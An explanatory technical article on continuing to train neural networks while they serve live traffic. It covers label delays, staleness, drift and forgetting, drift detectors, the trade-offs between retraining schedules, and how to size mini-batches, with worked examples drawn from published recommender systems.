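# Online mini-batch updating of neural networks in live systems: forgetting, drift and latency

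## What a live update is, step by step

Online mini-batch updating means continuing to train a neural network while it is in service, in small steps, on data its users have just produced. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit known examples. Many deployed networks keep the same weights until a new version replaces them, but a live system must keep answering requests while its weights change. Operators of video feeds, music services and advertising auctions run such systems because tastes and catalogues change faster than monthly releases can follow. However, training on new data can erase older abilities, the model can fit too closely to the last few minutes of traffic, and the updates use machines and network links that users' requests also need.

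The example here is a click predictor for a short-video feed, with invented round numbers. When someone opens the app, the predictor estimates the probability that they will tap on each candidate video, and the feed shows the videos with the highest estimates.

### From a request to new weights

A request's features are the user's identifier, the videos they watched recently, the hour, and each candidate video's identifier, author and length. The model looks up identifiers in an embedding table, which holds one learned vector per user or video and often makes up most of a recommender's size. The remaining weights, called dense weights, combine the vectors into p, the estimated probability of a click. Suppose p is 0.10 for a cooking video and the feed shows the video.

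The system then writes a log entry with the request's identifier, the videos it showed and the inputs the model had. If the trainer instead looked up the user's history twenty minutes later, that history could already include the tap on the cooking video, and the network would learn to predict an outcome from the outcome itself. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026), by Yandex Music's engineers, describes a guard against such mismatches in the Sona recommender. The serving software stores the cut-off time of the user's history with every answer, and later rebuilds the training example through the same computation that serves requests.

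Next the system records the outcome as a label, y. A tap gives y = 1. Without a tap there is no event, so the system has to wait for some period and then record y = 0. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the program that handles this step at ByteDance, called the online joiner. It reads one stream of user actions and another of features, neither guaranteed to be in time order, and pairs them by a key unique to each request. It stores features in memory and then on disk, because someone may buy a product days after seeing it.

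ByteDance's pipeline also discards many examples without a click, which can outnumber the clicks by orders of magnitude. This skews the predictions upwards. If the pipeline keeps one non-click in ten, the model learns odds ten times too high, and the serving software has to subtract ln 10, about 2.3, from the raw score to correct the skew.

Labelled examples enter a queue, the stream, in order of arrival. The trainer takes the next B examples as a mini-batch, averages their gradients, and uses the result to make one update to the weights of a training copy of the model. The serving copy keeps answering with older weights until it receives the new ones. At intervals of minutes, ByteDance transfers the embedding rows that training has updated since the last transfer. Liu and colleagues estimate the load at about 400 megabytes a minute if 100,000 rows change, for models of several terabytes.

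Once the new weights are in place, the next person to open the feed gets a slightly different ranking, and their taps become labels for later updates. The model therefore gets labels only for videos it ranked high enough to be shown.

### The gradient step

The rule for changing the weights is stochastic gradient descent. In the notation of *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), with B for the batch size, it reads:

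$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}_t}\nabla \ell(x, w_t)$$

Here t counts the steps, and $w_t$ is the list of all the weights before step t. The script letter $\mathcal{B}_t$ stands for the mini-batch, and x for one labelled example in it. The loss $\ell(x, w_t)$ measures how badly the network with weights $w_t$ did on x. Its gradient, $\nabla \ell$, has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight alone increases. Summing over the mini-batch and dividing by B averages the gradients. The update subtracts this average, scaled by η, to move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η is a small positive number that the engineer chooses to control the size of the move. Most trainers add refinements such as momentum, a running accumulation of past gradients.

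The usual loss for click prediction is binary cross-entropy, −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p). *X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train an advertising model. With p = 0.10 for the cooking video, the loss is 2.30 if the user taps and 0.11 if not, so an unexpected tap changes the weights much more than no tap does.

Suppose the network predicts a 10% chance of a tap (p = 0.10) for each of four people shown a video, and one of them taps. One of the network's weights is a constant that it adds to every score before converting the score to a probability. The gradient for this weight is p − y, which is −0.9 for the tap and +0.1 for each of the three others, or −0.15 on average. With η = 0.1, the constant rises by 0.015 and the predicted probability goes from 10% to about 10.14%. Since 25% of the group tapped, the update closed roughly a hundredth of the gap. But a feed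 that labels 2,000 examples a second and processes them in batches of 4,096 makes about 42,000 updates a day, so small changes in a consistent direction add up.

In the standard textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the trainer draws each mini-batch at random from the training data, so every batch is a fair sample of the whole. A live trainer usually takes examples as they arrive. This is the only difference between the two procedures, and it causes much of the trouble. Two seconds of traffic represent only the people using the feed in those two seconds, and the people using it at three in the morning differ from those using it in the early evening.

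Each step changes the embedding rows only for users and videos in the mini-batch, as Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*. It also changes the dense weights, which the model uses for every user.

### Three ways to keep a model current

A team that trains all day uses the same gradient step as one that trains once a year. The two differ in where training starts, which data they use, and when the updated model goes into service.

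Full retraining starts from fresh weights and runs through a long stretch of history, so the new model keeps none of the previous model's abilities or faults. It is also slow, and conditions change while it runs. Snap's *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes this problem for models that estimate how different users respond to the same change. Snap's engineers replaced full retraining with weekly training of the existing model on the latest completed experiments.

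Periodic fine-tuning starts from the current weights, trains on recent data, and ends in a release, after which the weights stay fixed until the next one. Ploshkin and colleagues fine-tune their ad model every day on clicks from the latest three days. *On the Practice of Scaling Search Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) reports that a model trained on a year of data and then fine-tuned on the most recent 140 days matches one trained from scratch. This result supports fine-tuning as a way to save compute at one point in time, but it doesn't show whether quality holds up after a hundred rounds in a row.

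With online updates, the training copy takes a step on each mini-batch as it arrives, and the operator publishes the result every few minutes. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, runs its live-stream advertising this way for more than 400 million daily users, according to *TAGR* (2026). In the extreme case, the batch size B is 1 and every example produces its own step. Dasari (2026) simulates this with a small linear model in *When to Retrain*. For large networks, single-example steps are too slow and too noisy.

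Real systems mix the three. When engineers at ByteDance change a model's architecture, they use batch training on stored history, then switch the same model to the live stream. At Yandex Music, the model that serves listeners receives new weights every ten minutes, while a larger teacher model that supplies some of its training targets is updated once a day.

### Two delays with one name

"Latency" has two meanings in this field, and the times they refer to can differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Yu and colleagues use it for the user's wait, which must stay under 20 milliseconds for 99% of requests (P99). The Yandex Music engineers use it for the time between a listener's action and the arrival of a model trained on it, typically 45 minutes. Dasari uses it for the time that retraining and deployment take while the old model keeps serving. Clearer terms are "serving latency" for the user's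 wait and "staleness" for the time between an event and the moment the serving weights reflect it.

Staleness is a sum:

staleness ≈ wait for the label + time to fill the mini-batch + time to compute the step + time to publish the weights

Queues between these stages add to the delay. For the video feed, suppose the system waits 15 minutes before it records a non-click. Filling a mini-batch takes B/r seconds, where B is the batch size and r is the number of examples arriving per second, so a mini-batch of 4,096 fills in about two seconds at 2,000 examples a second. The training step takes perhaps another second. If the system publishes new weights every ten minutes, a finished step waits five minutes on average for the next release, plus the transfer time. Waiting for labels and publishing weights take up nearly all of the twenty-odd minutes, and a trainer twice as fast would save only half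 a second. By contrast, a small shop that gets one labelled example every two seconds needs more than two hours to fill the same mini-batch.

Published systems look more like the big feed. At Yandex Music, a 15-minute window for collecting a listener's reactions and the ten-minute publishing cycle account for most of the 45-minute loop. *CS3* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and *Gryphon-v2* (2026), which describes a recommender that combines several ranking stages in one model, report loops of similar length.

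| System | How new weights go out | Time from event to serving weights |
|---|---|---|
| *Sona Technical Report*, music | every 10 minutes | 45 minutes (median), 60 minutes (P99) |
| Wang and colleagues, advertising | periodic synchronisation | often about 30 minutes, typically under an hour |
| *Gryphon-v2*, recommendation | every 10 minutes | typically under an hour |
| Ploshkin and colleagues, advertising | daily fine-tuning | about one to two days |

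Waiting for the label can take far longer than the rest of the update. Clicks follow within moments of an ad's appearance, but purchases often come much later, as *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) stresses, so a system that trains early has to work with incomplete labels. In *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict how long a viewer will watch a given streamer over the next three days. The complete label exists only after those three days, so a model trained on complete labels lags by at least that long, even on faster hardware.

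Publishing can also account for most of the update delay. Yu and colleagues estimate that sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte embedding table over a 100-gigabit link takes more than 26 minutes. The transfer competes with users' requests for the network, so publishing an update can also slow responses.

Staleness can also differ between parts of the same model, which a single figure doesn't show. ByteDance sends embedding rows every few minutes and dense weights once a day. In *Memory Layer*, Na, Yin and colleagues (2026) cut the delay for the vectors that represent videos on Instagram Reels from about five minutes to about 20 seconds. These vectors come from each video's own features, so a new video can have one before anyone has tapped on it.

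A model with day-old weights can still use fresh inputs. In the feed, the user's last ten taps can enter the next request as features within seconds. The model then reacts to this user's new interest in cooking, but it cannot have learned that cooking videos have become more popular overall since yesterday. Zhang and colleagues describe their own case as "features are fresh, but supervision is stale."

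### Drift, forgetting and two ways to keep score

Drift is a change over time in the data or in the correct answers, as when a dance craze makes people tap on clips they ignored last week. Dasari defines it more narrowly, as a change in the probability of the label given the features, so a change only in who uses the app doesn't count.

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data. The feed's predictor would show it if training on a week of football traffic ruined its estimates for cooking videos. Replay limits the loss by mixing stored older examples into each new mini-batch. It is also used outside recommendation. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes including examples from a language model's original training data during fine-tuning to preserve skills such as following instructions.

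Online accuracy is a model's accuracy on the next examples to arrive, measured before it trains on them. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) computes it as the share of correct predictions among all examples so far. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) makes the test stricter for image classifiers. As in a real service, its stream does not pause for training, so the last finished version of the model classifies new images while the next one trains.

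Accuracy is a poor measure of click prediction because, when one video in ten gets a click, a model that always predicts "no click" is right about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore keep the predict-then-train order but report AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random clicked example above a random unclicked one.

Retention is accuracy on held-out data from earlier periods, measured after later updates. A model can be accurate on the incoming stream and still have poor retention. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023), which used a large stream of time-stamped photographs, the method of selecting training examples with the best online accuracy had half the retention of ordinary replay.

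## Deciding whether to update the weights, and how often

Updating a live model is worthwhile only if old weights predict worse than updated ones. An operator can measure the difference before building an online trainer, using stored logs of past requests and what users did next. The operator trains a model on everything up to a Sunday night, for example, then freezes it and scores it on the following days' traffic in the order the events happened. A second copy starts from the same weights but keeps training, predicting each stretch of traffic before learning from it. The gap between the two copies' scores, plotted against the age of the frozen weights, shows how much staleness hurts predictions. The second copy is necessary because some days are harder to predict than others, so when the frozen model does badly on a Saturday, the updated one may do just as badly.

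Ploshkin and colleagues ran a version of this test on their ad ranker. They scored one fixed set of weights on one-day windows that began zero to four days after the last training example, and compared it with the production system on the same days. They measured its lead in normalised entropy, which is the model's average loss divided by the loss from always guessing the overall click rate. The lead shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day, even though the team kept the users' histories up to date. At that rate, four days would remove about a quarter of the 0.81% lead that the new model had in the main offline comparison.

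An average can hide which items lose most from delay. After Meta's engineers cut the delay for video vectors on Instagram Reels to about 20 seconds, recall for the newest videos more than doubled, according to Na and colleagues. The same release also gave a proper score to the 4% of videos that previously had none, so speed may not explain the whole gain. Still, an operator whose catalogue changes quickly should plot a separate curve for new items.

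Operators can also use the logs to measure how an update affects older abilities. In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026) trained one model on a year of book reviews and another on that year plus the next, then tested both on each year. To create a sudden change, they renamed half of the second year's books so that they looked new. For a matrix-factorisation model, which learns one vector per reader and per book, the extra training raised the hit rate (the share of readers whose held-out book appears in the top 20 suggestions) by 28 points on the second year and lowered it by about one point on the first. Because the second model trained on both years, this experiment tests full retraining. An online update trains only on new examples and can cause more forgetting.

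### ByteDance's two measurements

Liu and colleagues published both a replay and a live test in 2022, and the two gave very different results. The replay used a public dataset of seven days of ad impressions and clicks, in time order, from the advertising company Criteo. The model was DeepFM, a standard click predictor that combines a neural network with a simpler formula for pairs of features. They trained it on the first five days and split the last two into N equal pieces. For each piece, they copied the training model's weights to the serving model, scored the serving model on the piece, and then trained the training model on it. Setting N to 10, 50 and 100 gave intervals of about five hours, one hour and 30 minutes. Every run trained on the same examples, so the interval affected only how soon the serving model received the updated weights.

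| Interval between updates | AUC with online training | AUC without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

AUC is out of 100 here, and random guessing would score 50. Updating every five hours gave roughly two-thirds of the gain from updating every 30 minutes, and updating hourly gave roughly nine-tenths. Going from hourly to 30-minute updates added only 0.02 points.

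Across the three online results, the loss grows almost linearly, by about 0.03 points per hour of interval. If that rate had held for the full two days, the model without updates would have ended up about 1.5 points behind. It was less than 0.4 behind, so most of the loss seems to have come in the first hours. Three intervals on one dataset are too few to establish the shape of the curve, but a team that compares only one-day-old weights with two-day-old weights could miss most of the loss from stale weights.

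The simulation also makes short intervals look somewhat better than they would be in a live system, because it assumes that every label is complete when a piece ends and that the new weights go into service at once. If labels took 15 minutes to arrive, a model updated every 30 minutes would be noticeably staler in service than in the replay.

In the live test, Liu and colleagues compared online with batch training on one of ByteDance's advertising models for seven days. Online training improved AUC by 14.0% to 18.1% a day. In the Criteo replay, the gain of 0.37 points on a base of 79.43 was less than 0.5%, so the live gain was more than 30 times larger.

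Part of this difference may be real. New ads enter a live auction all the time, and a model that has never trained on an ad has no useful vector for its identifier. The live model can also train on clicks that its own rankings produced, whereas the Criteo logs came from another system.

The rest may come from the baseline. Liu and colleagues do not give the batch model's AUC, the age of its weights or how often the team retrained it. Their batch pipeline waits for data to accumulate in storage before training, which could mean a lag of a day or much longer. It is also unclear what the percentages are relative to. If the batch model's AUC was 75, a 16% increase would take it to 87, a very large jump for a click predictor. If the 16% applies to the model's margin over the 50 that random guessing would score, the AUC would rise from 75 to 79.

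The gap was 14.4% on the first day of the test and 15.2% on the seventh, with no clear trend in between. A baseline frozen at the start should have fallen further behind each day, so either the team kept retraining it or it was already so old that another week made little difference. The live test is good evidence that online training beat that particular batch pipeline, but another operator can't use it to predict the effect of moving from daily to hourly updates.

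### From a curve to an interval

Once an operator knows roughly how fast accuracy falls, the choice of interval becomes a small calculation. Suppose that each hour of age costs c dollars per hour in lost revenue, and that each update costs K dollars in computing, network traffic and tests. With an update every T hours, the weights are on average T/2 hours old, on top of any fixed delay. The cost per hour is

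$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{cT}{2}$$

and it is lowest at $T = \sqrt{2K/c}$. If an update costs $50 and c is $4, the best interval is five hours. Because of the square root, the update has to become 25 times cheaper, at $2, before hourly updates pay. Waiting for labels adds the same delay at every interval, so it doesn't change the best T, though it limits how fresh the weights can get.

The formula assumes that the loss grows steadily with the model's age, which the Criteo replay supports only for the first few hours. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (ICML 2025) treats the more general problem, where the best schedule depends on the costs of retraining and of mistakes, and on the model's future performance, which the operator has to forecast.

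Update intervals in recent reports cluster around two values. Some recommenders run a continuous loop that typically takes an hour or less, as at Yandex Music and in the Kuaishou advertising system of Wang and colleagues. Others update once a day. According to *TubiFM* (2026), the video-streaming service Tubi retrains its ranking model daily on recent viewing. *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a large platform that updates its main ranker daily, then trains an add-on module on the same day's data while keeping the main ranker's weights fixed. Language models can fall in between, as at the code-editor company Cursor, where a cycle takes about five hours.

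These figures show what engineers chose, but the reports seldom include the comparison that would justify the choice. In a live test, Yandex Music's system raised the number of active users by 4.53%, but it replaced a whole chain of recommenders with a single model, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of ten-minute updates. The type of product doesn't explain the choice either, since Kuaishou updates an advertising model about every half hour and Ploshkin's team updates one every day. Ploshkin and colleagues found a larger gain when there was no gap between training and test data, and they expect more frequent updates would help them too.

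### What kind of change is it?

The best interval between updates also depends on what is changing. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes virtual drift, a change in the inputs, from real drift, a change in the right answers for given inputs. An influx of teenagers to the video feed during the school holidays causes virtual drift, although each age group may like the same videos as before. Real drift happens when everyone tires of a dance craze, because the right videos to show the same users have changed.

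A model becomes wrong when the right answers change, but a change in the inputs may do no harm if the model already handles the kinds of request that have become common. Dasari checked a dataset of 590,000 card transactions and found that 190 of its 428 features had shifted between the first half and the second, yet the model's accuracy did not fall consistently. With that many transactions, a statistical test can flag shifts far too small to matter, and an operator who retrained after every flag would run updates that fixed nothing.

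Drift also varies in speed. Khan and Sadaoui's example of sudden drift is the change in consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist while the new one takes over, as when tastes in a product slowly change. Khan and Sadaoui count drift through intermediate stages, such as a changing climate, as a separate type. In recurring drift, an old pattern returns, as holiday shopping does every winter.

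Recurring drift is a problem for a model that trains on the latest data. By Sunday night, online updates have adjusted the feed's predictor to weekend users, and on Monday morning that adjustment is wrong. A model trained on many past weeks, with the day and hour among its features, may already have learned both patterns and need no update. An operator can check for recurring drift by looking in the replay for errors that rise and fall on a regular cycle.

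### Waiting for an alarm

Instead of choosing an interval, a team can leave the weights alone until a program detects drift. Khan and Sadaoui sort these detectors into three families. Distribution-based detectors compare recent inputs with older ones, so they need no labels, but they are prone to false alarms. Learner-based detectors watch the model's errors, and hybrid detectors combine the two methods. A widely used learner-based detector is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007. It records each prediction as 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong, and proceeds as follows:

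1. Add the newest result to a window of recent results.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, trying each possible split in turn.
3. Compare the error rates of the two parts.
4. If they differ by at least a threshold ε for any split, report drift and discard the older part. Otherwise keep the whole window and wait for the next result.

The threshold has to be large enough that chance differences rarely exceed it. For a window of n results, split into parts of sizes $n_0$ and $n_1$, it is

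$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\,\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}$$

where δ is the tolerated chance of a false alarm. (*Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) gives the same formula but takes m to be the harmonic mean of the two sizes, which is twice as large and makes the detector more easily triggered.)

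Suppose an image classifier has been wrong on 20% of its last 1,000 images. A new kind of camera comes into use, and the error rate jumps to 40%. With δ = 0.002, the comparison between the 1,000 old results and the new ones goes like this:

| New results since the jump | Rise in error rate | Threshold ε | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 28 points | no |
| 200 | 20 points | 21 points | no |
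| 250 | 20 points | 19 points | yes |

Detecting a doubling of the error rate takes between 200 and 250 labelled images. A smaller rise may never trigger the alarm. With only 1,000 old results for comparison, the threshold stays above 9 percentage points however many new results arrive, so a rise from 20% to 25% would go unnoticed.

Dasari tested such alarms as a retraining policy on simulated streams of 10,000 examples. The rule that generated the labels began to change halfway through each stream. The model was a linear classifier, frozen between retrains, with a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrains. The table shows accuracy after the change began.

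| When the model retrains | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors pass a set level | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN reports drift | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did much better than the alarm-based policies on sudden and gradual drift. ADWIN often missed gradual drift because a slow rise in errors produces no sharp contrast between the older and newer parts of its window. The policy with a fixed error threshold reacted to noise. When retraining was fast, it retrained an average of 11.7 times before the drift and not at all afterward. The alarm-based policies did better only under recurring drift, and that lead was too small to rule out chance.

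Dasari also ran every policy on a model that took a small training step after each example. On the simulated streams, this model reached 77.4% without retraining, and adding any of the three policies made no practical difference. Its advantage over a model frozen between scheduled retrainings varied by dataset, with 96.0% against 84.4% for detecting network intrusions but only 71.5% against 70.4% for predicting loan defaults. These results come from a linear model and labels that arrive immediately. A deep network can forget in ways that a linear model with ten features can't, so online updates may not make retraining unnecessary there.

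Late labels especially weaken error-based alarms. In the classifier example, if people check each image three days after the prediction, the alarm comes three days and some 250 images after the change. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that ADWIN and similar detectors compute their statistics only from examples whose labels have arrived. The error estimate is therefore out of date, and it is also biased if the delay depends on the label or the model's decision. In the video feed, a tap arrives within seconds but the system records a non-tap only after 15 minutes, so a detector that read labels as they came in would receive too high a share of taps.

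When labels arrive late, using a drift detector can make a model perform worse. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) describes a simulation of malware detection on Android apps in which labels arrived some days late. Adding a drift detector greatly improved the detection rate when labels were immediate, but with delayed labels, models that used detectors such as ADWIN caught less malware than models without one. What they learned after the detector signalled drift was already out of date.

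### Leaving the weights alone

Some systems can learn from their users without a training step. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) kept a language model's weights fixed and gave it an external memory, a searchable store of written lessons. They argue that each weight update needs training infrastructure, risks catastrophic forgetting and calls for a new round of safety tests. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

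The experiment used the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated customer. There are 97 tasks, and the agent succeeds if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. It starts without the bank's rules and has to find them in about 700 policy documents. The baseline agent could search these documents but remembered nothing between conversations. The other agents could also search a memory, which started empty and to which they added one rule of the form "when this happens, do that" after each conversation. Every agent went through the full set of tasks four times.

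The study compared two kinds of feedback. In one condition, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Mistral Large, a model with public weights, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts at baseline, 10.3% with success-or-failure feedback alone, and 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, went from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

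The agent learned less from one-bit feedback than from corrections, but what it learned was more reliable. After solving a task once, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% with corrections. The memory also carried over between models. Mistral Large reached 28.9% using lessons written by Claude Sonnet 5, which was better than it did with its own. Learning stored in weights doesn't transfer that way, so a team that replaces its model has to train the new one again.

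The agent met the same 97 tasks four times, so it may simply have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the customer behaves differently each time and that another model could use the rules. But on the first round, when the memory already held lessons from most of the earlier tasks, Mistral Large solved five tasks with one-bit feedback and nine with corrections, against six for the baseline. The study therefore gives evidence that memory helps with recurring problems, but only weak evidence that it helps with new ones. The feedback was also always correct, which no real customer service can count on. Since no agent in the study had its weights updated, the results do not show that memory works better than training.

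### When each choice wins

Freezing the weights is the right choice when the replay shows little loss over the longest period the team would realistically leave them unchanged, or when an update prevents too little loss to justify it. This is often true of small services. The shop from the earlier example, which needs more than two hours to fill one mini-batch, would gain little from a continuous trainer, but it can still refresh the model's inputs.

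An external memory suits a language model when someone can correct its mistakes in a sentence and the same kinds of cases recur. It is a poor fit for a click predictor, which needs slight shifts in its estimates for millions of people, because nobody could write those shifts down as rules.

Scheduled retraining is the better choice when the loss builds up over days, when complete labels take days to arrive, or when each new version has to pass lengthy tests. The interval between retrains has to be long enough to retrain and deploy the model. In Dasari's simulation, this took 520 steps but a retrain was scheduled every 500, so the system skipped every other one.

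Online updates are worthwhile when accuracy drops within hours, most labels arrive within minutes, and the stream is large enough to fill mini-batches quickly. Feeds and auctions with a constant supply of new items usually meet all three conditions. Even then, the operator should start with the longest update interval that keeps most of the gain. In the Criteo replay, that interval was about an hour. A shorter cycle would have added 0.02 points of AUC but doubled the number of releases to test.

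Drift alarms work best alongside a regular update schedule, to catch sudden changes between planned updates. To do this, they need labels that arrive quickly and a stable period long enough to compare against. If labels arrive late, a detector that monitors the inputs can alert an engineer, who should check whether accuracy has fallen before retraining.

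## Choosing the batch size

Live systems rarely train on each example as it arrives (batch size B = 1), even though this would seem to give the freshest model. The main reason is that a training step on one example takes almost as long as a step on a dozen.

### What the hardware allows

Some of the work in a training step takes the same time whatever the batch size. The processor has to start each of the network's operations, and the trainer has to fetch embedding rows from the machines that store them and send the changed rows back. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) describes Google advertising models with hundreds of embedding tables spread over separate machines. Each machine would normally receive thousands of network calls per step. Google's engineers merge them into one pair per step, but even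 a step on a single example needs that pair.

Let a be this fixed time and c the extra time for each example, so that a step on B examples takes a + cB seconds. The stream delivers B examples every B/r seconds. The trainer therefore keeps up only if

$$a + cB \le \frac{B}{r}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad B \ge \frac{ar}{1 - cr}$$

The second form applies when cr is below 1. If cr is 1 or more, processing the examples alone takes all the available time, so no batch size is large enough.

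Suppose that 1,000 examples arrive per second and each update takes 40 milliseconds plus 0.5 milliseconds per example. A batch of b examples takes b milliseconds to arrive and 40 + 0.5b milliseconds to process, so updates keep up with arrivals only if b is at least 80.

| B | Time to fill the batch | Time for the step | Share of time the device is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ms | 40.5 ms | cannot keep up |
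| 80 | 80 ms | 80 ms | 100% |
| 128 | 128 ms | 104 ms | 81% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 ms | 552 ms | 54% |

With B = 1, the trainer takes 40.5 milliseconds to process each millisecond of data. After an hour, it would have processed only the first 89 seconds of the stream. Forty more devices would not help, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another.

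The device is busy for a fraction cr + ar/B of the time. Larger batches shrink only the second term, so at average traffic the device is busy at least half the time at any batch size. The remaining capacity has to absorb peak traffic. With B = 128, the trainer falls behind once traffic passes about 1,230 examples a second, only 23% above the average. The smallest workable batch is 240 at 1,500 examples a second and 1,520 at 1,900. At 2,000, no batch size keeps up, so the operator has to speed up the step itself or skip some batches.

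The fixed time and the time per example vary between models. In *Stochastic Communication Avoidance for Recommendation Systems* (2024), a click predictor running on two older graphics cards took 94, 148, 264 and 465 milliseconds for batches of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 examples. (The tables label these figures as seconds, but only milliseconds fit the time for a full pass over the data.) A straight line through the four timings gives a fixed time of about 40 milliseconds, the same as in the invented example, and about 0.026 milliseconds per example, roughly a twentieth of the invented figure. At 1,000 examples a second, such a trainer could keep up with batches as small as about 41, if the line holds that far below the smallest batch tested.

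In training a large language model, the fixed time takes up a much smaller share of the total than in a click predictor, because each sequence requires so much arithmetic. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) timed the training of Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, on eight AMD processors with sequences of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). A batch of one still ran about 30% slower per token than larger batches. Part of the slowdown came from the gaps between operations, which hardly change with batch size. Another part came from inefficient software, since one attention operation took longer on one sequence than on two.

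Small devices gain more from batching. Prashanthi, Kesanapalli and Simmhan (2022), in *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices*, trained image classifiers on small computers of the kind used in robots and cameras. A step on eight images took 1.4 times as long as a step on one. The gains run out at larger batch sizes, as López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, found with an image classifier on a workstation.

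| Trainer | Change in batch size | Change in examples per second |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 to 128 | 50 times as many |
| Prashanthi and colleagues, image classifier | 1 to 8 | 5.7 times as many |
| Kurzynski and colleagues, language model | 1 to 2 or 4 | about 1.4 times as many |
| *Stochastic Communication Avoidance for Recommendation Systems*, click predictor | 2,048 to 16,384 | 1.6 times as many |
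| López-Rauhut and colleagues, image classifier | 256 to 512 | 1.02 times as many per joule of energy |

An operator can find a and c for a particular model in a few minutes by timing steps at four or five batch sizes and fitting a line.

### Batch size and learning rate

The hardware sets a lower limit on the batch size B but doesn't determine how far above that limit B should be. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, but the model then takes fewer steps to adapt as the data change. A model with a single weight is enough to work out the trade-off.

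Suppose the best value of this weight moves steadily by u per second, as the right score for a video might on the day it becomes popular. Each example gives a measurement of how far the weight is from its best value, with noise of variance s². Averaging B independent examples reduces the variance to s²/B. Each step then removes a fraction h of the measured error. With a squared-error loss, h is the learning rate.

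Consider the lag first. Between two steps, the best value moves by uB/r. If the weight is behind by e just before a step, the step shrinks the gap to (1 − h)e, and the next stretch of movement adds uB/r. In the long run the two effects balance:

$$e = (1-h)\,e + \frac{uB}{r} \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{uB}{rh}$$

The noise settles in the same way. A step keeps a share 1 − h of the weight's earlier random error and adds h times the new batch's error. These errors are independent, so their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its share. The long-run variance V satisfies

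$$V = (1-h)^2\,V + \frac{h^2 s^2}{B} \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{h\,s^2}{(2-h)\,B}$$

The lag depends on B and h only through the ratio B/h. So does the noise variance, apart from the factor 2 − h, which stays close to 2 until h gets near 1. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate therefore leaves the lag unchanged and the noise almost unchanged. This is the linear scaling rule, which *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* applied to image classifiers.

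Provided h is small, the squared lag plus the noise variance is smallest when h/B is the cube root of 4u²/(r²s²). With u = 0.01, s² = 1 and 1,000 examples a second as before, the best h is about 0.00074B. The lag is then 0.0135 at every batch size, which is the distance the target moves in 1.35 seconds.

The lag formula omits two delays because it treats every example as if it were measured at the moment of the step. The average example is already B/(2r) seconds old when its batch fills, and the step takes another a + cB seconds. The last column adds both delays.

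| B | h | Noise variance | Total delay just before new weights arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00074 | 0.00037 | grows without limit |
| 128 | 0.095 | 0.00039 | 1.5 seconds |
| 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.00060 | 2.4 seconds |

Noise variance is only 5% higher with batches of 128 than with single examples, so it gives almost no reason to prefer either size. The fixed time that each step takes rules out single examples. With batches of 1,024, the noise variance is 60% higher and the delay is nearly a second longer.

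All of this assumes that the engineer adjusts the learning rate. If h stayed at 0.00074 while the batch grew from 1 to 128, the weight would trail its target by almost three minutes instead of 1.35 seconds.

The batch size also has an upper limit. The rule makes h equal to 1 at a batch of about 1,350, where each step moves fully to the latest batch's average. Beyond that, steps overshoot, and once h passes 2 the errors grow with every step. The limit rises when the target moves more slowly, and with drift a hundred times slower, h reaches 1 at a batch of about 29,000.

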